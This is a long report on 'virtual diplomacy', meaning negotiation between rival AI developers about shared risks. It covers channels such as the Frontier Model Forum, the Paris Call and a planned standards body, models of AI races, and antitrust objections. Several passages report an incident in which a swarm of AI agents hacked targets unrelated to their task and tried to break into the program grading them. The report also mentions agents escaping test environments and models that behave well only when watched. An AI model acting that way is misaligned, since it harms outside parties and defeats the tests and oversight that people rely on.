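# Virtual diplomacy between AI developers: the concept, the existing channels and the evidence that the practice is spreading

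## What virtual diplomacy means and how its spread can be judged

In artificial intelligence (AI), virtual diplomacy is ongoing negotiation between representatives of rival AI developers about the risks they share, without a merger or binding law. The developers are mostly companies that train models at or near the most capable level of the time, known as frontier developers. They include OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini), with Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the French company Mistral competing to varying degrees. These firms compete for customers, staff and computing power, but they also send representatives to meet one another, share information about dangers, negotiate common rules and sign commitments that no court would enforce. Some people expect such talks to make AI safer, while others see a potential cartel or a poor substitute for government.

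Journalists have compared AI developers to states. When the G7 leaders met in France in June 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral sat at the table with them. The news site Axios wrote that the executives behaved as though they too were heads of state, according to InternetUA's *Новий світовий порядок* (2026), a Ukrainian retelling. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met separately with many national leaders and told them that OpenAI is an American company and will follow American law. Being subject to national law distinguishes these companies from states. A US court can strike down an agreement between two companies because it restrains trade, whereas no court does this to a treaty between two governments.

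### Where the term comes from

The phrase "virtual diplomacy" is older than any of the leading AI laboratories. The United States Institute of Peace, which the US Congress set up to study and prevent conflict, began a Virtual Diplomacy Initiative in 1995 and held a conference under that title in Washington in April 1997. (Wikipedia's editors credit Nabil Ayad with coining the term in 1986 but cite no source.) *Diffusion of Diplomacy*, written in July 2001 by the initiative's two directors, Brown and Studemeister, describes two concerns: how governments could use information technology to manage international conflict, and how the same technology forced new competitors and new practices on dealings between states.

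When applied to governments' own use of technology, "virtual" means little more than "by computer network". Foreign ministries have since extended that sense to AI. Mint's *Singapore's top diplomat has been talking about the uses of AI* reports that Singapore's foreign minister has built a searchable archive of speeches and transcripts with an open-source AI tool, and that the US State Department uses AI to translate and summarise documents. A single event can involve both the older and the newer sense. On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about fifty politicians, researchers and company heads to agree on the Paris Call, a text about AI safety. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took part by video.

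The entry of new competitors into diplomacy is more relevant to AI companies. Brown and Studemeister take their definition of traditional diplomacy, the art of advancing national interests by persuasion, from the Canadian diplomat Gordon Smith. They argued that cheap communications had spread this art to non-state actors, meaning any person or organisation that assumes parity with states, openly or by implication. Their examples include the campaign to ban land mines, which Jody Williams coordinated by e-mail from a town in Vermont across more than 700 organisations in over 60 countries, and the activists who pressed PepsiCo to leave Burma in 1997. *Virtual Diplomacy* (Brown and Studemeister, 2001), a longer article from the same year, counts multinational corporations among the new contenders for international power.

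The idea that a company can act as a diplomat is a quarter of a century old, but the idea that rival companies can be diplomats to each other is harder to find in this literature. The essay on diffusion describes campaigners pressing governments, rebels appealing to world opinion and students pressing a soft-drink company, but none of its cases shows two competitors negotiating. The closest is a proposal by Jean-François Rischard, then a vice president of the World Bank, for networks of governments, companies and non-governmental organisations that would set norms without treaties and publish ratings of who kept them. He hoped that exposure would enforce the norms in place of a court. Several of the arrangements that AI companies have since joined are based on the same hope.

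By 2001, Brown and Studemeister were also willing to apply the word "diplomacy" to everyone who speaks and acts globally to arbitrate, negotiate, mediate or represent some public. That definition is too broad for judging whether a practice has spread, because nearly every press release would count, though it may describe the internet age well enough. They also thought that those who hoarded information would be distrusted and, in a sense, shunned. However, AI developers keep much of what they know secret, for commercial reasons and sometimes for safety, and still find partners.

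The term "virtual diplomacy" does not seem to have a settled use for dealings between AI developers. Searches of the web, news and research preprints in December 2026 found none. The nearest established phrase, "AI diplomacy", usually means diplomacy between states about AI. The Oxford AI Governance Initiative's *Oxford AI Diplomacy Lab*, for example, works on the capacity of officials and the design of multilateral forums. The definition at the start is therefore this report's own. It keeps the older literature's idea that private bodies can take on diplomacy, but drops the requirement that diplomacy be conducted by computer.

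### A four-part test

A channel is a standing or repeated arrangement through which developers communicate about shared risks. An arrangement qualifies if it meets four conditions:

- **Rivalry.** The parties compete with each other. A laboratory's talks with the company that rents it computers are ordinary business.
- **Authority.** The people in the room can speak for their companies, at least to the extent of disclosing something or accepting a draft on the company's behalf.
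- **Repetition.** The parties meet or write more than once, so that each can find out whether the other kept its word.
- **Exchange.** They negotiate a text or a rule, or hand over something of value such as a test result, a warning or access to a model.

Authority is the hardest of these to establish from outside, and rank offers only a clue. When King Charles III gathered AI companies in Scotland in September 2026, Anthropic sent its head of global affairs. When he launched a set of principles with them at Buckingham Palace on 4 December, the company sent its regional policy leader, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). The change may reflect only who was in London, though a foreign ministry would read something into a similar change by another government.

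The working group on a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), the self-regulatory body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, is a clear case of virtual diplomacy. The three companies sell competing models. *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported on 15 September that OpenAI had confirmed the work on the record, so the company stands behind its delegates. According to unnamed people who spoke to The Information, the group has been weighing candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser. They also said it has drafted a list of functions: support for outside testing before a model's release, rules for reporting safety incidents, a method for carrying out promises the laboratories have already made, and accreditation of auditors. 李 retold these details in Chinese in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.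 It is safe to infer from this work that the group has met more than once.

A jointly signed open letter is a borderline case of virtual diplomacy. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement urging the US government to back an international effort to build the tools for deliberately steering the pace of automated AI development. The signatories work for rival companies, and somebody must have settled the wording, but they signed as individuals and addressed a government. If the chief executives had signed after several rounds of drafting, the letter would meet every condition except repetition, and it would meet that too if the drafting group stayed together afterwards.

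Ten companies signed the Paris Call as companies, alongside six governments, and the Dutch foreign ministry filed the text among its diplomatic statements as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories undertook to establish a "structured framework for cooperation" and to begin with a common approach to evaluating frontier models. If developers keep meeting to write that approach, they will have a channel; otherwise the Call will have been a ceremony that produced some useful promises.

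Conference appearances don't count as virtual diplomacy. In November 2026 Altman told an audience at a conference run by the news outlet Semafor that outside opinions on safety work would become more and more valuable. Anthropic's staff could read the remark the next day like anyone else. If Amodei had joined him on stage, the event would have brought together rivals who can speak for their firms, but two executives answering a moderator tell each other nothing they would withhold from the press, and the panel is over within the hour. They may say more backstage, but outsiders can't count those conversations. Any tally of channels is therefore a minimum, covering only those that companies announce or somebody leaks.

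### Tracks, and three neighbouring practices

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track I talks are between officials. Track II talks involve only private individuals, such as scholars, engineers or retired officers; William Davidson and Joseph Montville contrasted "track two" with official diplomacy in a 1981 article. Track 1.5 talks include both officials and private individuals. Writers on AI have used these labels mostly for relations between the United States and China. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)*, published in 2021, recommends adding Track 1.5 and Track II talks to official contact, because security questions can get stuck among other business in Track I. Chinese and Western groups held a dozen such discussions between 2023 and September 2026, according to a column in Jewish World Review.

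Diplomatic track labels fit companies badly. Executives from OpenAI and Anthropic are private individuals, so a meeting between them counts as Track II. The usual Track II participant can only take an idea home and hope that a minister listens, but these executives are discussing their own companies' conduct and may help decide what those companies train and when they release it. A reader can therefore learn from a track label whether governments were present, but very little about how important the meeting was.

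Lobbying differs from virtual diplomacy in its audience, because a lobbyist wants a decision from government. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* discusses the AI executives' proposal to the G7 for common standards, which was lobbying in that respect. But companies need some agreement among themselves to make a joint proposal, and reaching that agreement can be virtual diplomacy even when the proposal goes straight to a minister.

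A trade association is an organisation with members, staff and dues that acts for an industry, whereas virtual diplomacy is an activity that can take place within one. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), the industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023, is a channel for virtual diplomacy when members use it to warn each other of a danger. When it publishes a paper for legislators, it is acting as an ordinary trade association. In a joint venture, companies put money, staff or property into a common enterprise and share what it earns. Parties to virtual diplomacy keep their own products, prices and accounts, and any of them can leave without dividing up assets.

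### The main channels by date

Some of the entries below are meetings that a government or a monarch called. They belong here because rival developers made commitments at them or as a result of them, though some would fail the four-part test.

- **July 2023:** four developers found the FMF.
- **May 2024:** at the Seoul AI summit, sixteen companies promise to publish their safety frameworks (policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do on finding them) before the next summit in France, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts.
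- **August 2025:** OpenAI and Anthropic publish the results of safety tests that each ran on the other's models.
- **September 2026:** OpenAI confirms the plan for a standards body; The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* puts the hoped-for launch at the end of 2026 or early 2027. News coverage up to 4 December shows no launch.
- **29 September 2026:** six US companies sign the White House Accord, a voluntary page on internal controls and audits.
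- **9 November 2026:** ten companies and six countries sign the Paris Call; Google and Meta do not.
- **3 December 2026:** the Accord's signatories meet US officials and set dates for carrying it out, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.
- **4 December 2026:** executives of six firms attend the launch of King Charles's Dumfries House Principles, which, The National notes, do not aim to shape future regulation.

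### What it would mean for the practice to spread

Seven of these eight entries fall within about two and a half years, and five within the last four months, but the dates alone don't show that virtual diplomacy is spreading from one firm to another. Everett Rogers, the American sociologist whose *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962) founded much of the field, defined diffusion as the process by which people communicate an innovation through certain channels, over time, among the members of a social system. His "channels" are any means of communication, from television to a neighbour's advice, and an innovation only has to seem new to the person adopting it. By this definition, several firms can take up a practice in the same year without diffusion if none of them learned it from another.

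Three different things might spread among AI developers, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

Membership of a body is the easiest sign of spread to count. The Paris Call stays open to new endorsements, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, so anyone can check whether the list grows. But signing requires little of a company. BetaKit added that it was not yet known how the signatories would enforce their promises, and a longer list would not change that.

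A practice such as publishing a safety framework or admitting outside assessors can spread between companies that belong to no common body, but it is hard to decide what counts as the same practice. In September 2026 Anthropic said it would set up a programme of embedded evaluators, outside assessors with lasting access inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI's would have "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI named four organisations whose staff would do the work. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could see the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen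 the relationships. OpenAI has adopted the practice if that only requires placing outside assessors inside the company, but on Von Arx's account it has not if they must also be treated like employees.

The general habit of setting up channels is the hardest to observe and arguably matters most, because it would outlast any one forum. Evidence of it would be developers that had dealt with each other once opening a second arrangement unprompted, or firms with no such history starting one. It therefore matters who called a meeting. The White House, the Élysée and Buckingham Palace hosted much of the activity of late 2026, and accepting a head of state's invitation does not show that a company has a habit of negotiating with competitors.

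For all three, the main rival explanation is a common cause: an outside event that moves several firms at once without any of them influencing another. Anthropologists have long worried about the reverse error, which is to treat societies with similar customs as independent cases when they might have copied one another. Francis Galton raised this objection in 1888, and it is still called Galton's problem. A researcher can make either mistake when studying a handful of AI companies in one industry that face the same governments and the same newspapers. For example, Altman promised embedded assessors at OpenAI after Anthropic announced its own programme, which suggests imitation. But his promise also followed news that OpenAI's autonomous agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which gave OpenAI a reason to act whatever Anthropic did.

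Dates help show whether one firm copied another, since a firm cannot copy what has not yet happened. A known route between them also helps, such as a shared working group or an employee who changed companies. The best evidence would come from a firm that the outside event did not affect. At the White House on 3 December, the six signatories of the Accord agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. If all six have auditors in January, that will not be evidence of diffusion, because the shared deadline explains it. Neither Microsoft nor Mistral signed the Accord. If either hires an auditor on similar terms in 2027, after dealing with the signatories and before any regulator demands it, that would be much better evidence that the practice had spread from one developer to another.

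## The case that rival developers can and should negotiate with each other

Supporters of talks between rival AI developers argue that each company would take more care if it could count on the others to do the same, and that dealing with them is the only way to learn whether they will. Anthropic's Dario Amodei made the most prominent statement of this view in September 2026. Researchers at OpenAI and Oxford had worked out much of the reasoning years earlier, and were more precise about when talks would help and when they could do harm.

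### Amodei's three steps

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. He wrote that AI had been advancing far faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. His other reason was July's attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program grading them. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet. He asked every frontier company to act as if the attack had happened to it.

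Amodei proposes that companies keep training models but take enough time to align them (make them reliably do what people intend) and build safeguards, and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. He thought the pause others called for in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. Slowing down to study them, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, so an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

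His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators, as Anthropic has promised to do on its own. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
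3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Only the second step requires rival companies to negotiate with each other. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the US law firm Holland & Knight, describes what they might discuss. They could agree on checkpoints, under which a model that can exploit software flaws on its own at a certain rate would have to pass set alignment tests before its developer took it further. Amodei also suggested limits on the computing power used in training, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. He accepts that some of this would need government mediation or a waiver of antitrust law. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would cover common standards, but none of its reported functions would limit the pace of development.

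Amodei sees voluntary agreement between companies as a stopgap until regulation is in place. In a passage that The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes, he calls regulation the most effective way to slow down, because it also covers companies that are unwilling to cooperate. But laws take time, so in the meantime companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards", as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him. He expects that work to go better once permanent evaluators can verify what each company does. Eleven weeks later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, restated the second of his three steps as democratic governments and industry governing the pace together, and proposed five principles for a law.

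### Who backed him

The heads of three competitors endorsed the essay within 48 hours, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. Altman wrote that he agreed on the need to pace the frontier and that his company had been discussing it in recent weeks. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Two months before the essay, Amodei and several of his co-founders had signed the employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier", and Anthropic had endorsed it, according to thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

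These endorsements commit the companies to little. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman's statement nor Musk's fully supports the plan. Altman promised to match the first step, which a company can take alone, and neither man offered to negotiate limits on development. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would be a much weaker form of pacing. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face episode ran on an internal OpenAI research model, according to Holland & Knight, so a rule about public releases would not have prevented it.

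Governments were less receptive. President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development, as Alberto reports. Amodei's second step depends on at least the US government, since he thinks the limits that matter most for pacing need its help.

### Why companies find it hard to be careful alone

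Social scientists describe the companies' situation as a collective action problem, in which every member of a group would be better off if all of them acted, but each has a reason not to act alone. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) applied the idea to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three worked at OpenAI. They define responsible development as keeping the risk of harm at a level that most people would tolerate, and having enough evidence to show it. This requires money for testing and research. It also takes time, and delay can hurt a company if the first to market gains customers, data and staff that latecomers cannot easily win back.

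In most industries, customers, courts and regulators make unsafe products costly for the company that sells them. Askell and colleagues argue that these pressures are weaker in AI. Buyers can't easily judge the safety of a complex model, so they can't refuse to pay for a dangerous one. Some harm also falls on people who never bought anything, just as a car with faulty brakes endangers pedestrians as well as the people inside. A company that expects its competitors to take less care may therefore take less care than its own managers would like.

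Seven years later, 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* described the same problem: each week that a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. OpenAI allowed for this pressure in 2025, when it changed its safety framework so that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

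This argument assumes that companies gain an advantage by being first in AI. Askell and colleagues concede that the advantage may be small or nonexistent, since latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Companies would then have less reason to rush and less need to negotiate. Askell and colleagues present their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage, and they make no forecast.

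Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum later reviewed the research on collective action in AI. In de Neufville's summary for the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, the proposed solutions fall into three groups: government regulation, private markets and self-organisation by the community involved. Virtual diplomacy is a form of self-organisation. Anthropic has long preferred something closer to a market, which Amodei calls the "Race to the Top". He tells people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to explain this to the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this explanation a few times.

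The method needs no meetings and raises no antitrust questions, but Amodei admits that it works best for the leading company, and a company that leads also speeds up the field. The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's example induces others to race towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) as well as towards better practices. Competing for job candidates is also a poor way to get rivals to adopt the kind of caution that slows them down most. A rival can copy a publication policy with little sacrifice, but it would lose six months by copying a six-month delay while others press on.

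### Five conditions that talks could change

Askell and colleagues name five factors that make cooperation more likely: developers have high trust in each other, all of them gain a lot if everyone cooperates, a company loses little if it cooperates and the others don't, a company gains little by exploiting the others' cooperation, and all of them lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

In an invented example, two companies each choose between care and haste. Each earns 10 if both take care and 4 if both are hasty. If only one takes care, it earns nothing and its hasty rival earns 9. If a company thinks there is an 80% chance that its rival will take care, care and haste are both worth 8 on average (80% of 10 for care, and 80% of 9 plus 20% of 4 for haste). Below 80%, haste is worth more. So even though both companies do best when both are careful, each needs a lot of trust in the other before it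 will risk being careful.

Talks can raise trust directly, because companies that meet repeatedly can compare what each promised with what it did. They can also change the other four factors, and each change lowers the trust that a company needs:

- **Exposure.** Companies can take small steps in turn, or all start on an agreed date, so that a careful company learns early that it is alone. If it then earns 2 instead of nothing, the trust it needs falls from 80% to 67%.
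- **Advantage.** An evaluator who reports broken promises leaves a hasty company less time to profit from them. If it earns 7 instead of 9, the figure is 57%.
- **Shared gains.** Companies can split the cost of safety research or accept one test in place of several. If mutual care is worth 12 instead of 10, the figure is again 57%.
- **Shared losses.** Talks cannot make a disaster worse, but a company that hears about its rivals' accidents may realise that mutual haste is more dangerous than it thought. If it values that outcome at 2 instead of 4, the figure is 67%.

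Askell and colleagues recommend four strategies that resemble these changes: correcting harmful misconceptions about AI development, working together on shared research and engineering problems, opening more of the work to oversight, and rewarding companies that meet safety standards. Companies could do much of the first two through ordinary contact between their researchers. The other two need someone to set a standard and check that companies meet it.

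Trust is not always enough. If the hasty company in the example earned 12, more than the 10 it would get from mutual care, haste would be the better choice whatever its rival did. Reassurance would then achieve nothing, and talks would help only if they produced penalties or monitoring that made haste less profitable. It therefore matters whether AI developers want to slow down but are afraid to go first, or whether each would rather see the others slow down. Public statements suggest the first, but companies give up little by making them. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) describes Anthropic's announcement in November that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. That is better evidence, though about only one company, because a delay requires a sacrifice.

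### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, expresses the worry about haste as a mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

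Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the second team by *D*. The leader wants its safety level, *s*, to be as high as possible without tempting the second team to overtake. To overtake, the second team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − *D*. Its expected gain would then be roughly *s* − *D*, compared with *s* × (1 − *e*) if it lets the leader win. Overtaking is not worthwhile if *s* − *D* is no greater than *s* × (1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of *D*/*e*, or complete safety if *D* is at least as large as *e*.

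With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety level is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and the risk of disaster is 75%. If enmity falls to 0.4 while the technology and the lead stay the same, the safety level rises to 0.5 and the risk falls to 50%. If enmity falls to 0.2 or less, the leader takes every precaution and the risk disappears.

Lower enmity cuts the risk because a second team that minds defeat less has less reason to gamble. Suppose the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. At an enmity of 0.8, the second team expects a payoff of only 0.1 if it accepts defeat and nearly 0.3 if it overtakes, so it races, and the leader has to cut its precautions to stay ahead. At an enmity of 0.4, accepting defeat is worth 0.3, so the second team gains nothing by racing and the leader can stay at 0.5.

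Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams lower enmity by building trust, sharing technologies or discoveries, merging into joint projects or agreeing on common aims. Rival companies could do all of these, except merging, through virtual diplomacy. Armstrong and colleagues add that teams with less enmity could also agree to be safer than competition alone would make them. This would be harder, since the team in second place could then gain by breaking the agreement.

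### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that knowledge of capabilities can increase the danger. They compared teams that know nobody's capabilities (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Capabilities vary evenly between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, skill decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety. When µ is small, a reckless team can easily beat a better one. For two teams, their formulas give these average risks of disaster:

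| µ | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0% | 27% | 35% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0% | 16% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 69% | 81% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 38% | 76% | 59% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. They cannot tell when the race is close, so they choose one level of safety for all cases. When teams know everyone's capabilities, they can see that a race is close, and the leader then abandons its precautions. Knowing everyone's capabilities is more dangerous than knowing only one's own in the first two rows, where skill matters more, but safer in the last two. In those last two rows, a team that knows only that it is weak will gamble in case its rival is weak too, whereas a leader that can see it is comfortably ahead has no need to.

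In 2013 the three authors thought AI researchers were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Today's developers run the same public tests on their models and publish the scores, so they mostly face a choice between the last two columns.

What developers disclose through these channels therefore matters as much as whether the channels exist. A company that tells its rivals how its agents escaped from a test environment, or how to detect a model that behaves well only when it knows it is being watched, helps them be safe without necessarily revealing who is ahead. But if it tells them that its unreleased model is nearly as good as theirs, the leader has a reason to hurry. Many useful warnings both improve safety and add to the pressure to hurry, because reporting that a model can now do something dangerous also reveals how capable it is.

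Secrecy also makes it harder to build trust, as Armstrong and colleagues note. In a rough comparison using the table, two teams with µ at 2 and enmity at 0.8 face a 27% risk when each knows only its own capabilities. Disclosing their capabilities fully raises the risk to 35% if they remain as hostile as before, but lowers it to 19% if it halves their enmity. Embedded evaluators might build some of that trust without the disclosure, since they could confirm that a company had kept to a limit without telling its rivals how strong its models are.

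### Limits of the model

The percentages are useful for their direction, because nobody has measured enmity or µ for real companies. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their model simplifies by assuming that all teams are equally hostile to each other, know capabilities either exactly or not at all, and settle at once on their final safety levels. The model also assumes a finish line, whereas Askell and colleagues think AI development may be a perpetual race to stay ahead. They cite research suggesting that such races tend to produce one dominant company, and that a leader has less reason to sacrifice safety for speed as its lead grows. In the 2013 model, the leader's safety level also rises with *D*.

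Teams in that model cannot choose to stop. In a more recent model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, two players can pause or race. A New Indian Express column describes the four possible outcomes: both pause, both race, both would like to pause but fear the other will not, or the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up. Agreement is least likely when both believe the winner takes everything. According to the column, Amodei expects the last outcome with China and hopes to prevent it by restricting exports of advanced chips. In the model, however, that outcome ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as more damaging, not when it has fewer chips. If so, information about accidents may be the most valuable thing one rival can give another.

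The column also expresses doubt that anyone can police a limit on recursive self-improvement, because a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. Embedded evaluators would resolve that objection only at companies that admit them.

Others who favour slowing down doubt that agreement among Western companies would gain enough time. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is much shorter, so he thinks a deal between countries is probably necessary. Amodei hopes that an extra year or two would help a great deal. If so, talks among a few American companies could achieve much of what he wants, but on Lifland's estimate they would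 be at most a first step.

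## The case that such talks restrict competition

The argument for talks is that AI companies would all be better off if they all held back, but each would lose out by holding back alone. The members of a price-fixing cartel are in the same position. If "care" stood for a high price and "haste" for a low one, the invented example in the previous section could describe two cement makers. Monitors and penalties help companies keep an agreement to be careful, and they help a cartel keep its prices high in the same way.

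Cement buyers gain when sellers undercut each other, whereas the public may lose when AI companies skip safety tests to be first. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is delaying a model to make it safer or to save money, and it may have both motives. Critics of virtual diplomacy think that companies with so much to gain from holding back together should not decide among themselves when it is necessary.

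### How an agreement could harm customers and smaller rivals

An agreement on the pace of releases would limit what customers get. AI developers compete largely by releasing better models, and each release pushes rivals to improve theirs or charge less. If the leading developers agreed to release less often, each could keep charging for its current model and spend less on the next one, without fear of losing customers to the others. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026), Andrew Ferguson called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" in August 2026, citing the arrival of new models almost every week. Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US antitrust law alongside the Justice Department.

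An agreement on standards could shut out smaller rivals. If a standard cost every company $20 million a year to meet, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 20% for one that earns $100 million. Leaders who write the standard can also choose requirements that they already meet. *Incumbent Advantage*, an article in the newsletter AI Central, makes this charge against the White House Accord. The Accord's signatories already have safety teams and board oversight of the kind it lists, whereas mid-sized competitors and developers of open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) would have to build them if Congress turned the Accord into law. The article gives no figures for the cost, so the size of the disadvantage is unknown.

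If three leading companies agreed to slow down, a fourth could release a better model and take their customers unless something kept it out. Ferguson therefore worries most about companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. Three days after Amodei's September essay, Ferguson said at Georgetown University that such companies want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", and that "everyone should be deeply suspicious". The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* notes that he was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. He later called asking for both "moat-digging", a business term for making a company's position hard to challenge.

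Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to letting "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" write the rules. Gomez has an interest in the matter because Cohere competes with those companies, but Cohere is also the kind of company that an agreement among the leaders might harm. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it frightened the public to get rules that suited it. Sacks was talking about Anthropic's lobbying, so his charge bears on talks between rivals only if those talks lead to joint lobbying.

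*Trump Smashes the 'Paced' Frontier AI Race* (2026), an opinion piece in the conservative outlet Townhall, argues that a slowdown would prop up a "duopoly" of OpenAI and Anthropic, and points out that Amodei asked for a slowdown while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The timing is a fair reason to examine his motives. However, a slowdown could also give competitors that did not join time to catch up with the leaders.

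### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US antitrust law of 1890, outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so the courts apply the law only to unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff has to show that separate companies made an agreement that restrained trade unreasonably. A company that slows down on its own does not break section 1, so Anthropic's six-week delay in November is lawful under this section if Anthropic decided on it alone.

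Courts condemn some kinds of agreement outright, or "per se", because judges have learned from experience that they almost always harm customers. These include agreements between rivals to fix prices, restrict output or divide up markets. The companies cannot defend themselves by arguing that their prices were fair or their motives good, and the Justice Department can prosecute them as criminals.

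Courts weigh most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which has three steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harms competition, for example by raising prices or lowering quality.
2. The companies show that it also helps competition, perhaps by making possible a product that none could offer alone.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have got the same benefit in a less restrictive way.

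Safety is a weak defence under either procedure. In a case decided in 1978, an engineers' society defended its ban on price competition among members by arguing that such competition would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court replied that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that the engineers could not defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself was unreasonable. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, an article from the US law and national security site Just Security (2026), also warns that public safety justifications "do not fare well" even under the rule of reason. An AI company would do better to argue that an agreement improved its products or made buyers more willing to trust them.

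### Where four kinds of talk fall

Sharing threat data carries the least antitrust risk. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of information about cyberattacks. Their statement covered technical details, such as the signs of a particular attack and ways to defend against it. Mondaq's October 2026 legal analysis, *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, contrasts these details with prices, costs, customers and strategic plans, which remain sensitive. Congress went further in 2015 with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which exempts the sharing of specified cybersecurity information from antitrust law. Neither the 2014 statement nor the Act was written for dangers that come from an AI model itself. Two companies that share findings about a model that hides its reasoning are probably acting lawfully, but no statute guarantees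 this.

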